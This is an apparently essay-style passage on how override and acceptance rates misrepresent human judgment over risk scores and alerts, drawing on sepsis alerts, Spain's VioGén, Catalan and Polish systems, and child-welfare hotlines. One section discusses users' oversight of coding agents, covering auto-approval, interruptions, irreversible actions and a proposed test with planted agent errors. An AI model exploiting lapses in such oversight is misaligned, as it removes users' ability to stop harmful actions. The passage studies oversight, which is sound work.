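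In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used prediction tool. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), an opinion article, cites this figure from other research. Staff may never have read the other 87%, so those alerts were not necessarily overridden.

Ignoring sepsis alerts may sometimes be reasonable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested the second version of the Epic model at one regional health system. Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a time, and when the researchers simulated this, the model's AUC fell to 0.53. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Muting after early false alarms had suppressed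 later alerts that might have been useful. Override rates can't include muted alerts, even if the decision to mute them mattered most.

More detailed evidence comes from primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a tool that used a large language model to review clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans during nearly 40,000 visits. The tool showed green for no concern and yellow for a moderate concern. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could leave the decision unchanged. OpenAI made the model and funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

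The clinics randomly gave half of their clinicians access to the tool. For the other half, it ran in the background without showing them anything. Researchers can use this control group to estimate what clinicians would have done without the alerts, which they can't do with ordinary override logs.

The main measure of use was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last assessment of at least one part of the clinician's work was red. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts appeared to have little effect. Korom and colleagues note that clinicians might have missed the alerts, seen them but not read them, or decided not to follow them.

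The clinics then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% in the control group. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. Clinicians were therefore probably not just rewording their notes to make red alerts disappear.

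It is less clear whether the clinicians were exercising more judgment. They may have recognized their mistakes once they read the alerts, or they may have complied because managers were watching how often they left visits in red. By the end, the clinicians with the lowest rates left none in red. But the reviewing physicians found a clinically meaningful error in only 46% of the diagnoses left in red, so a clinician who changes every red diagnosis may be changing some that an independent physician would have accepted.

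Clinicians also began to avoid triggering red alerts. In the group with access to the tool, the share of visits in which its first assessment of any part of the work was red fell from 45% to 35%. The advice had started to change people's first answers, as it did for the students who learned from an advisor in Schultze and colleagues' experiments. Neither an override rate nor the "left in red" rate would capture this change.

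### Warnings and recommendations that stand

A doctor who pays no attention to medication warnings will usually override them, because overriding is the default. With risk scores, the default is to confirm, so a police officer who pays no attention to them will confirm them.

| Design | Result of giving it no thought | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Passive warning beside an order | The order stands | Override |
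| Interrupting warning | The order stands after a click or two | Override |
| Output that stands unless changed | The output stands | Acceptance |

The bone-age tool that Lebovitz and colleagues observed made acceptance the default, because its estimate was already in the radiologist's report. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' experiments had to enter a second answer after seeing the AI's, so their task did not favor accepting or overriding in the same way. Differences in override rates between these designs would therefore reflect the defaults more than the people using them.

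An interrupting alert can also contain a default that favors acceptance. In Samal and colleagues' study, the recommended medication was already selected when the alert appeared. Four doctors seem to have accepted and signed such an order by mistake. One patient later noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it. The record showed an accepted recommendation until the doctor removed the drug, replying that there may have been a misunderstanding.

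## Override rates in policing, prisons and business

Spain has real police officers like the one who confirms 95 risk scores out of 100. When a woman there reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer answers questions about the attack, the man and her circumstances. VioGén, the police's risk assessment system, adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which stands unless the officer changes it. According to The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls, while those at extreme risk get 24-hour surveillance.

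### The source of the VioGén figure

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, reports that officers keep the risk level the system assigns in 95% of cases. It credits the figure to Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis at the Autonomous University of Madrid. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also cites a 2014 study. The New York Times attributes the figure to officials, who may have counted again or repeated the earlier figure.

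The system has changed a good deal since 2014. Its developers validated the fourth version of the questionnaire on cases from late 2015, and the police adopted a fifth version in March 2019. The original 95% figure therefore probably describes a version that officers stopped using years ago.

Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which turns a share of scores into a share of officers. Suppose 100 officers assess 20 women each and raise 100 of the 2,000 scores. Every officer might have raised one score, or five officers might have raised all 20 of theirs and the other 95 none. Officers keep 95% of scores in both cases, but 95% of officers leave every score unchanged only in the second.

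### Scores that officers can only raise

VioGén's rules let officers raise a risk level but not lower it. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the interior ministry's security department, kept this rule in the protocol that took effect on June 30, 2025. An officer who thinks a level is too high has to leave it in place, which is logged as an acceptance.

Suppose an officer assesses 100 women and forms an independent view of each case:

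| Officer's view of the assigned level | Cases | What the officer can do | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| About right | 80 | Keep it | Acceptance |
| Too low | 5 | Raise it | Override |
| Too high | 15 | Keep it | Acceptance |

The officer disagrees with the system in 20 cases and overrides it whenever the rules allow, but the acceptance rate is still 95%. An auditor who knew that the officer would have agreed with 80 scores unaided, and applied the acceptance formula, would conclude that the officer gave way in 75% of disagreements. The officer did accept the system's score in those cases, but only because the rules did not allow an override.

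The rule can't affect every case. Eticas reproduces government figures showing that about 45% of active cases in 2021 were at the lowest level, "unappreciated" risk, which nobody could have lowered anyway. In the other 55% or so, an officer might have thought the level too high.

There is a reasonable argument for letting officers raise risk scores but not lower them. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the system, argues that false alarms do less damage in police work than in court, because many police measures focus on protecting the woman and don't restrict the man's rights. Missing a dangerous case is much worse. But under this rule, the override rate measures only disagreement with scores that officers think are too low.

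The protocol also limits the grounds for raising a score. After the first assessment, officers may raise it if they have evidence not reflected in the questionnaire's indicators and consider the change necessary to protect the woman better. An officer who only thinks the formula gives too little weight to jealousy, which the questionnaire already covers, doesn't seem to have grounds for an override.

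### Judgments outside the override log

Officers also influence the score before it appears. They fill in the questionnaire after comparing what the woman says with other sources, marking each indicator as present, absent or unknown. Two officers can reasonably answer differently. The book on VioGén reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.73 for the questionnaire, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Officers can complete the questionnaire as many times as necessary within 72 hours before sending the file to court, and only the last version counts. Suppose an officer thinks a "low" score is wrong, speaks to a neighbor and learns that the man has threatened to kill himself. The officer changes one answer from "unknown" to "yes", and the score rises to "medium". The officer's assessment determined the result, but the log records only that the officer accepted the system's final score. An officer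 could also answer doubtful questions to reach a particular score, even a lower one, although the rules forbid lowering the score directly. If the system keeps earlier versions of the questionnaire, an auditor could look for answers that changed after the first score appeared.

Officers can sometimes reduce protection without using the risk score. Under the protocol, they can make a case inactive, whatever its risk level, when protection is impossible or unnecessary, for example because the man is in prison. A move abroad normally has the same effect, unless the officer protecting the woman decides otherwise. An officer who learns that a woman's former partner has left the country can't change her score from "high" to "low", but may be able to end active police monitoring.

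Changes to the risk assessment system can also alter the override rate, even if officers' judgment stays the same. Since 2019, VioGén has run a second calculation for the risk of homicide, which can raise the main score automatically. If officers would have raised some of those scores themselves, those cases now count as acceptances instead of overrides. The 2025 protocol also abolished the "unappreciated" level, so officers can no longer raise a woman's risk from "unappreciated" to "low". If such increases had made up three of every five overrides, abolishing the level would cut the override rate from 5% to 2%.

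### The auditors' reading and the ministry's

Eticas concludes from the 95% that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency" to the system. Eticas' summary of the audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, makes the stronger claim that the system decides which protection each woman receives.

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad describes the same arrangement in almost opposite terms. Its protocol states that the officer supervises and makes the final decision, agreeing or disagreeing with the system, based on the available information and the officer's knowledge and experience. It classifies the questionnaire as "semi-actuarial", meaning that professionals can modify the calculated level. Eticas calls the system actuarial, a term the protocol reserves for tools whose results professionals can't modify.

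The ministry's account shows that officers have the authority to change the score, at least in one direction, but not that they use it. To support their conclusion, the auditors would need to estimate how often officers would have chosen a different level on their own, and Eticas had no access to the system's data. Officers must gather evidence before they see a score, unlike someone who opens a file and finds the answer already filled in. But they can mark 35 indicators as present or absent without forming a view of how much danger a woman is in.

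Eticas' best evidence of deference is an observation it cites from Estévez Mendoza (2020), that officers relied more on automatic scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their work. If the cases were otherwise similar, this would suggest that some officers accept scores because they lack time to question them. But the pandemic also changed how couples lived and which women could reach a police station, so the cases may have differed too.

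The New York Times reviewed judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after a VioGén assessment and found that 55 had been scored as negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. Even without those problems, the deaths would show that the assessments were wrong, but not that officers had stopped using their own judgment. Police interviewed Stefany González Escarraman for about five hours before VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge then refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record, and her husband killed her about a month later. The judge's reliance on the score may have mattered more than the officers', but the police override rate doesn't cover it.

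A single override can be more informative than the rate if the reasons for it are recorded. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) describes a case from the Basque Country, where police use a different questionnaire, the EPV, and send its result to the judge with their report. The EPV rated a woman's former husband as low risk. The judge read in the police report that the man had been walking around her home and ringing the entryphone, which the EPV did not take into account, and treated the case as high risk. A different report would probably have led to a different decision. Valdivia and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it can't show how often judges override the EPV in this way.

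### Prison staff in Catalonia and job centers in Poland

Catalan prisons use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, harm themselves or others, or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff interview inmates every six months and enter their findings, and the algorithm calculates a low, medium or high risk level. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that level fits the data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official, Jordi Camps, as saying that validators reach the same level as the algorithm in 95% of cases, "if not more".

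This is one official's spoken estimate, not a published count, and it covers only the risk level, not what happens to the inmate. Camps told AlgorithmWatch that staff use the result as a guide but are not bound by it, so an inmate with a low score may stay in prison and one with a high score may get out. Even if validators confirm nearly every score, the staff who decide on leave could depart from the scores often or hardly ever. To find out how often they do, an auditor would have to compare scores with decisions on leave, transfers and parole.

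Eticas also audited RisCanvi. Desmarais reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that many staff distrusted the system and had no training in how it weights risk factors. If the validators share that distrust, habit or fear of blame would be a more plausible explanation for a 95% match than faith in the algorithm. But the people Eticas interviewed weren't necessarily validators, and its chief executive, Gemma Galdon Clavell, acknowledged that there is no data on how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions.

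The two audits also judge discretion differently. Eticas criticized VioGén because officers so seldom depart from its scores, but it criticized RisCanvi for failing to standardize outcomes and reduce discretion. These views could be compatible, since the systems have different purposes. But an organization that introduces an algorithm to make decisions more uniform should expect fewer overrides if the algorithm works as intended. A low override rate would then count as success by the standard applied to RisCanvi, but as lost control by the standard applied to VioGén.

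The override rate was even lower in Poland, where job centers used a program from 2014 to 2019 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile, but Niklas (2019) reports in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The explanations he reports are a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the process was objective. Only the last is an opinion about the program. Clerks who lacked time or feared repercussions might have disagreed with many profiles but left them unchanged.

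### How procedures raise or lower the rate

VioGén's risk level stands unless an officer changes it, and raising it creates work. Each level carries compulsory protection measures and a deadline for reassessment. A woman at medium risk must be reassessed within 30 days and a woman at high risk within seven, so an officer who raises a woman's level from medium to high commits colleagues to assessing her about four times as often. An officer who cannot arrange the required measures must notify someone with the authority to assign more people and equipment.

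These demands fall on police who may already be overstretched. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that his area receives about 20 new cases a day, and a police union said that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer there may believe that a woman is in more danger than her score indicates, but also that no one is available to protect her properly. If the officer then kept the score, it would be more because of the staff shortage than because of a belief in the algorithm.

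Requiring a written reason only for overrides discourages them. Eticas recommends that officers give a justification with every VioGén score, which would make accepting a score as much work as raising it. This would remove one reason for automatic acceptance, though officers could soon learn a standard sentence that fits most cases.

When a supervisor must approve overrides, it is harder to tell whose judgment the override rate reflects. Suppose an officer asks to raise ten scores out of 100 and a supervisor approves five. The log of final decisions shows an override rate of 5%, but the officer disagreed with the system in 10% of cases. If the officer learns which requests the supervisor rejects and stops making them, requests will also fall to five, and even a record of requests will no longer show the other disagreements. To measure the officer's judgment, an organization would need to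 record the score the officer thinks is right before anyone considers approval.

Ujué Agudo, a researcher who studies how artificial intelligence influences decisions, similarly suggested to The New York Times that people state their decision before seeing the system's. An officer using VioGén could choose a risk level after completing the questionnaire and before the program displays its own. This would take a few seconds and would record the officer's initial judgment, which the existing override rate lacks. It would also show when the officer thought the level should be lower, without allowing the officer to lower it.

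### Expected ranges in prisons and probation

Some correctional agencies treat both very low and very high override rates as warning signs. *Objective Prison Classification* (Austin and Hardyman, 2004), a guide for American prison systems, suggests that staff should override between 5% and 15% of the security levels that a scoring form produces. VioGén's 5% would be at the bottom of this range and the Polish rate well below it.

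A range like this can help a manager decide which prisons to examine. A prison with an override rate of 1% may have staff who approve the form's result without checking it, and one with a rate of 30% may have a form that no longer suits its inmates. But a rate of 10% could come from careful staff or from staff who raise the security level of everyone convicted of a certain offense.

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, tested whether predictions improved when American probation officers changed the calculated risk levels of people they supervised. Nearly all the changes were upward. People whom officers moved up reoffended at rates closer to those of their original level, and the classifications predicted reoffending less well after the overrides than before.

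This is evidence against the overrides as predictions, but it is not conclusive. Officers watch people at higher levels more closely, which may prevent some offenses and make a correct override look mistaken. Officers may also have considered how serious a new offense would be, not only how likely. A man with a small chance of committing a very serious crime might reasonably receive closer supervision than his score implies.

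The overrides changed how closely officers supervised people, regardless of their effect on accuracy. They are evidence of retained judgment if officers raised supervision levels because of what they read in particular files, but not if office practice was to raise the level for everyone convicted of the same kind of offense.

### Overrides as a cost to firms

Businesses, by contrast, tend to worry that overrides will make decisions worse. If a program makes better decisions than employees do, every override is a possible loss, and a manager may want to know whether to allow overrides at all.

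In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) compared results at a car parts retailer with and without merchants' power to override a program's decisions about which products to stock. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones, probably because the program had little sales history for newer products and merchants knew things about them that weren't in its data.

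The result suggests that firms should allow overrides on new products and restrict them on mature ones. The loss on mature products also shows that merchants had real discretion, because overrides could reduce profit only if they changed decisions. Unchanged profits would not have shown this, since merchants might have made no overrides, or good and bad ones might have canceled out.

Hiring produces a similar result. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers could still hire whom they liked, and the study counted an exception when a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one. After firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions ended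 up with employees who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

Managers who made more exceptions did not do better, as they should have if exceptions mostly reflected useful private knowledge, such as a good impression in an interview. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. But a biased manager is still making the decision. A manager who hires an applicant the test rated yellow because the two of them attended the same school has let a personal assessment, though a bad one, outweigh the test.

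The exception rate can't distinguish a manager who interviews every applicant and happens to prefer the green applicants from one who hires from the top of the list without interviewing anyone. The researchers designed these studies to test whether discretion is worth having, so they didn't need to tell such managers apart, but an auditor interested in control would.

### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

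Programmers increasingly use coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run commands and edit files over many steps. By default, an agent may ask the user for permission before some actions. Users can also let it carry on without asking and stop it if something looks wrong.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with several hundred sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user.

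Experienced users' interruptions suggest that some of them have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and intervening. If we looked only at approvals, these users would seem to have given up control. In sessions with automatic approval, every action is accepted unless the user steps in, and nobody has considered most of those actions separately. The change may be sensible, because a person who has clicked "approve" on 50 harmless commands may barely read the next one, and could pay more attention when free to follow the overall direction of the work.

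The figures are also compatible with users paying less attention. Experienced users may give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt each turn. Suppose a user interrupts once every 100 minutes on average. That user will interrupt about 5% of five-minute turns and nearly 10% of ten-minute turns, so the rate per turn would almost double without the user becoming more watchful. An interruption also may not be a correction, since users also stop an agent to add a detail they forgot. The comparison is partly between different people, because those who dislike working with an agent may never reach several hundred sessions.

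The two forms of control also differ in what they can prevent. A user who approves each action can refuse a command that would delete a database, while one who relies on interrupting the agent has to notice the command in time and, once it has run, can only prevent further damage. This difference hardly matters for edits to a file with saved earlier versions. But unless users exclude irreversible actions from automatic approval, they give up control over those actions that no later interruption can restore.

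Researchers could measure how much control users keep by planting errors. In a harmless test project, an agent would depart from its instructions at a random point. Some users would approve each action and others would rely on interrupting the agent, and the researchers would record who stopped it and how soon. If experienced users with automatic approval caught as many departures as those who approved every request, they would still have control but would exercise it by interrupting. If they noticed only when the finished program failed, their ability to interrupt would have lost most of its value.

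## Field studies that vary what the decision-maker sees

Researchers can plant errors in a harmless test project, but a wrong score on a live report of violence or child abuse could leave someone in danger. Field studies therefore use other sources of variation: a fault that shows people wrong scores, a technical limit that stops the score from appearing, or a random choice of who may see it. In all three designs, researchers compare decisions on similar cases in which people saw different things. If the cases are similar, the difference in people's decisions shows how much the score influenced them.

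### What a group without the score adds

Suppose a police force randomly divides 1,000 reports into two groups of 500. The program scores every report, but officers see the scores in only one group. Their decisions match the program's scores in 410 reports (82%) when the scores are hidden and 475 (95%) when they are visible. The hidden-score group provides an estimate of q, the rate at which officers would agree with the program without seeing its scores. The acceptance formula uses this rate, which can't be found in a log. Officers follow the program in (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 72%, of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

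Chance differences between the groups make this estimate uncertain. With 500 reports in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%. With only 50 in each, it would run from about 35% to 100%.

Researchers can also miss the influence of a score by comparing only the overall rate of decisions. In this invented example, each group has 100 reports:

| Program's score | Reports in each group | Officers choose "high", score hidden | Officers choose "high", score visible |
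|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Low | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When officers see the score, their agreement with the program rises from 60 reports to 80. The total number of "high" choices doesn't show this effect. It stays at 50 because the score pushes as many decisions up as down.

The score must have changed at least 20 decisions in 100, but it could have changed as many as 60. That would happen if officers adopted the program's answer in all 40 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it and, perhaps out of distrust, rejected its answer in 20 cases where they would otherwise have agreed. The comparison also cannot identify which decisions changed, because officers decide each report only once, with or without the score.

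### The Allegheny glitch

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a program to help workers at its child abuse hotline. For each report, a worker decides whether to screen it in, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. The program used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If it gave any child a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, it flagged the report as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

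A fault in the program's database queries put zeros in place of some of the information about families. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but the wrong ones were usually too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the workers did not know about the fault. However, they could look up the correct records in another system, and they saw the score only after entering the details of the call.

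De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each worker saw with the corrected score that the program should have shown. This allows two tests:

| Reports compared | Meaning of a difference in screen-in rates |
|---|---|
| Same shown score, different corrected scores | Workers used information beyond the shown score |
| Same corrected score, different shown scores | The shown score moved the workers |

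In the first test, among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Workers who simply followed the score would have screened in both groups at the same rate.

For the second test, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at reports that should have had a mandatory flag. Workers screened these in at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests the score had little influence on their decisions. Yet the screen-in rate for such reports had risen from 58% to 71% when the county introduced the program. The overall rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigated as many reports as it had staff for. Comparing only overall rates would therefore not have revealed the change.

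Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a later paper also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest how both findings could be true. Most of the reports that should have been flagged still showed fairly high scores. The program may also have made workers pay more attention to family history in general, including in reports with a wrong score. Comparing reports with different shown scores would not reveal such a change in how workers judged them.

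The fault also did not distribute errors at random, as an experiment would have. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other information about the report. If a family had few records, the fault presumably had little to erase. Among reports with the same corrected score, those whose shown score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in. After investigation, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services for the family or a reopened case. These reports therefore seem to have been more serious in ways that the corrected score did not capture.

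This weakens the second test, because a low score could have discouraged workers from screening in these reports while the seriousness of the reports encouraged them to, leaving no visible effect. Fogliato and colleagues therefore conclude that the data can show that workers did not follow the score blindly, but that decisions alone cannot establish that a wrong score misled them.

### Wrong flags

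Workers screened in 66% of all reports the program flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence that workers recognized some of the errors.

Every report in this comparison had a flag, so it does not show whether a mistaken flag influenced workers. In a later analysis, Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with a mistaken flag to similar reports with a correct score and no flag. They estimated that the mistakenly flagged reports had about 2.4 times the odds of being screened in. Once investigated, those reports seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The higher odds are compatible with the earlier comparison, because workers may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still have screened in some reports because of them.

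Both results are fragile. The later analysis included only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so different decisions on four of them would have moved the screen-in rate by about 10 percentage points. The estimated increase in the odds was also not statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02).

Even with more cases, the influence of a flag would be hard to interpret, because the flag both warned of high risk and made screening out more work. A worker who screened in a report with a mistaken flag may have believed the warning, or may have disagreed but decided not to ask a supervisor for approval to screen it out. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some workers the same warning without requiring approval.

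### Experienced and newer workers

The workers in the first Allegheny study had learned to screen reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired after the program was introduced would be as good at noticing its errors. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the introduction, with 16 junior workers, who had started afterwards, and 49 temporary workers.

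Junior workers' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers' did. After adjustment for the details of the report, the supervisor and the month, each extra point on the shown score was associated with a 1.1 percentage point rise in the chance that a junior worker would screen in a report, compared with 0.8 points for a senior worker.

These figures do not measure how much the score changed anyone's decisions, because workers who read the same family records the program uses would tend to agree with it even if they never saw the score. Fogliato and colleagues found that, on average, decisions were related to the corrected score about as strongly before the program existed as after, apart from an extra rise in screen-ins for reports that qualified for a flag. The juniors may have relied on the score more than the seniors did, or their own judgments of family histories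 may have been closer to the program's.

The fault provides better evidence. Cheng and Chouldechova looked at reports without a mandatory flag for which they had both scores. When the shown score was too low, every group was more likely to screen in the report than when the same score was correct:

| Workers | Increase in screen-in rate when the shown score was too low |
|---|---|
| Senior | 13.8 points |
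| Junior | 14.8 points |
| Temporary | 14.0 points |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that workers needed experience screening without the program to notice what a low score had missed. But the juniors worked alongside seniors and might have learned from them, so the results could be different in an office where nobody had ever screened without a score.

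Workers were much less responsive to scores that were too high. Among reports without a mandatory flag, no group screened in those with scores that were too high at a significantly lower rate than those for which the same score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that such errors may be harder to spot and that workers may care more about avoiding missed cases. A record of an earlier injury gives a worker a definite reason to distrust a low score, but an absence of worrying records is a weaker reason to distrust a high one, since the worker might assume that the program had found something else.

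### A score for morning sessions only

The score may also be missing by accident. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States that introduced a similar program in December 2021. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met in one-hour sessions to discuss up to four reports of child abuse or neglect. For technical reasons, the county's system could display the score in morning sessions but not afternoon ones.

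Morning and afternoon teams may differ for reasons unrelated to the score, so the natural method is a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect = (morning rate after − morning rate before) − (afternoon rate after − afternoon rate before)

If the morning screen-in rate fell from 45% to 42% when the program began, while the afternoon rate rose from 40% to 41%, the estimated effect would be −4 percentage points (−3 − 1). The estimate is valid only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the program.

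The paper's abstract describes such a comparison, based on about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, where each observation is one child in one report. But Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that they could not carry it out. Unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating morning and afternoon sessions before the program began, so two of the four rates in the formula were unavailable. Their reported regressions for availability of the score use about 22,800 observations and adjust for other differences between sessions.

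In the simplest regression, availability of the score went with a screen-in rate 3.6 percentage points lower. The most detailed one adjusts for the supervisor, the date and the features of the report, and allows the effect to vary with predicted risk. Adding its coefficients gives these estimates:

| Predicted risk | Change in screen-in rate when the score was available |
|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points |
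| Low | −4.0 points |
| Medium | −2.2 points |
| High | +4.8 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points |

The estimate for very low-risk reports is not statistically significant on its own, but the 8.5-point gap between very low-risk and high-risk reports is. The pattern resembles the invented example in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Haim and Vaithianathan, however, conclude that access reduced screen-ins for low-risk reports and had no effect on higher-risk ones.

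A simpler comparison from the same paper suggests the opposite. After the program arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of observations and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both. The score's effect would be about −4 percentage points if morning teams had already screened in 15 points more than afternoon teams before they had the score, and about +6 if that earlier gap was only five points. Without the earlier rates, the regressions are only suggestive evidence of the score's effect.

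Teams could also choose not to open the score when it was available. If they opened it for three quarters of morning reports, an average effect of three points across all morning reports would imply an average effect of four points on the reports for which they opened it, provided that making the score available changed nothing else. Comparing reports for which teams did and did not open the score would be less reliable, because teams may open it mainly when they are unsure.

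Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were concentrated in the first months and then weakened, but do not estimate by how much. Teams opened the score more often as the effects weakened. They may have started to ignore it, the program's predictions may have become less accurate, or caseworkers may have absorbed the program's way of judging families.

That last possibility is a problem for the comparison because team membership changed from session to session. A caseworker who learned from scores in the morning could apply what they learned in the afternoon. Decisions in the two sessions would then become more similar even as the program's influence grew. A study can reduce this problem by withholding the score from some people throughout, as the Nairobi clinics did by giving their language-model tool to only half of their clinicians.

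### Changes of color

Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether teams responded to how the program displayed risk. The screen gave each score a category and a color, from green for very low risk to red for very high risk. Using a regression discontinuity design, they compared reports that had nearly the same predicted probability but fell on opposite sides of a boundary between colors. If teams treated these reports differently, the label would be the likely reason.

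Crossing most boundaries made no difference. Crossing from orange to red raised both the screen-in rate and the formal investigation rate, while crossing from very low to low risk unexpectedly reduced the screen-in rate. The researchers examined several boundaries and outcomes, so some of these results could be due to chance.

If the orange-to-red result is real, it is better evidence of deference than an ordinary response to a higher score would be, because a change of color at almost the same predicted risk gives a team much less information about the child than a large difference in risk does. The county had not told teams to treat red as an instruction to investigate, though some may have read it that way.

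The design requires reports on either side of a boundary to be alike. Fogliato and colleagues chose not to use it in Allegheny because that program's inputs changed in steps. A report just above a boundary might include one more event in the family's history than a report just below it, and that event could affect a worker's decision even if the worker never looked at the score.

### Random access to the score

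Random assignment avoids uncertainty about whether the compared cases are alike. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) randomly varied whether child protection workers could see an algorithm's assessment when deciding which reports to investigate. Access to the assessment reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29% and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children.

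The fall in injuries suggests that access to the algorithm changed what workers did, but it does not show that they deferred to the algorithm. Grimon and Mills found that workers with access scrutinized complementary information more effectively, particularly information that the algorithm emphasized. A worker might see a high score, return to the family's history and notice a pattern of injuries. The score would then have influenced the decision, but the worker would have decided differently if the history had contained nothing worrying.

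Studies also need the group without access because workers recognize risk without the tool. In *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, a preliminary evaluation halfway through a trial, Grimon and Mills reported that workers were already sensitive to underlying risk.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomized evaluation in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score with the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk but changed little for the others. An average across all the children would dilute such an effect. If a score raised placements by 10 percentage points among the riskiest tenth and changed nothing else,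 the overall rate would rise by only one point.

The Northampton results show that supervisors responded to high scores, and the later fall in maltreatment referrals suggests that the response often helped. But a supervisor could have examined the riskiest families more closely or just acted on the score, and either could have reduced referrals.

In the recorded meetings of the Douglas County trial, teams reached an initial decision before they opened the score, so the trial could measure only the effect of seeing the score late in the discussion. A county that put the score at the top of the file might find a much larger effect with the same program and staff.

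Without recordings, researchers can still look for signs of persuasion or deference by using facts that the program does not know. The program that Haim and Vaithianathan studied ignored the new allegation and relied on earlier records, so every report contained such facts. In policing, an equivalent might be a threat made that morning. The figures below, also invented, are for reports that the program scores as "high", half of which involve a recent threat. They show how often officers choose "high" at two police stations:

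| | Recent threat | No recent threat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stations, score hidden | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| First station, score visible | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Second station, score visible | 70% | 70% | 70% |

At both stations, the score raises the average by 20 points. Officers at the first station still respond to the threat as strongly as they did without the score, which suggests that they treat the score as additional evidence. At the second station, the threat no longer makes any difference. The officers there may have stopped reading the files, or may read them but disregard what they find.

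De-Arteaga and colleagues' first test used similar reasoning. When they held the displayed score constant, hotline workers' decisions still varied with information the program lacked because of the fault. But the Allegheny data could not show whether workers would have responded more strongly to that information without a score. A randomized trial could, by measuring the same relationship in a group that saw no score.

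### Risk scores in court

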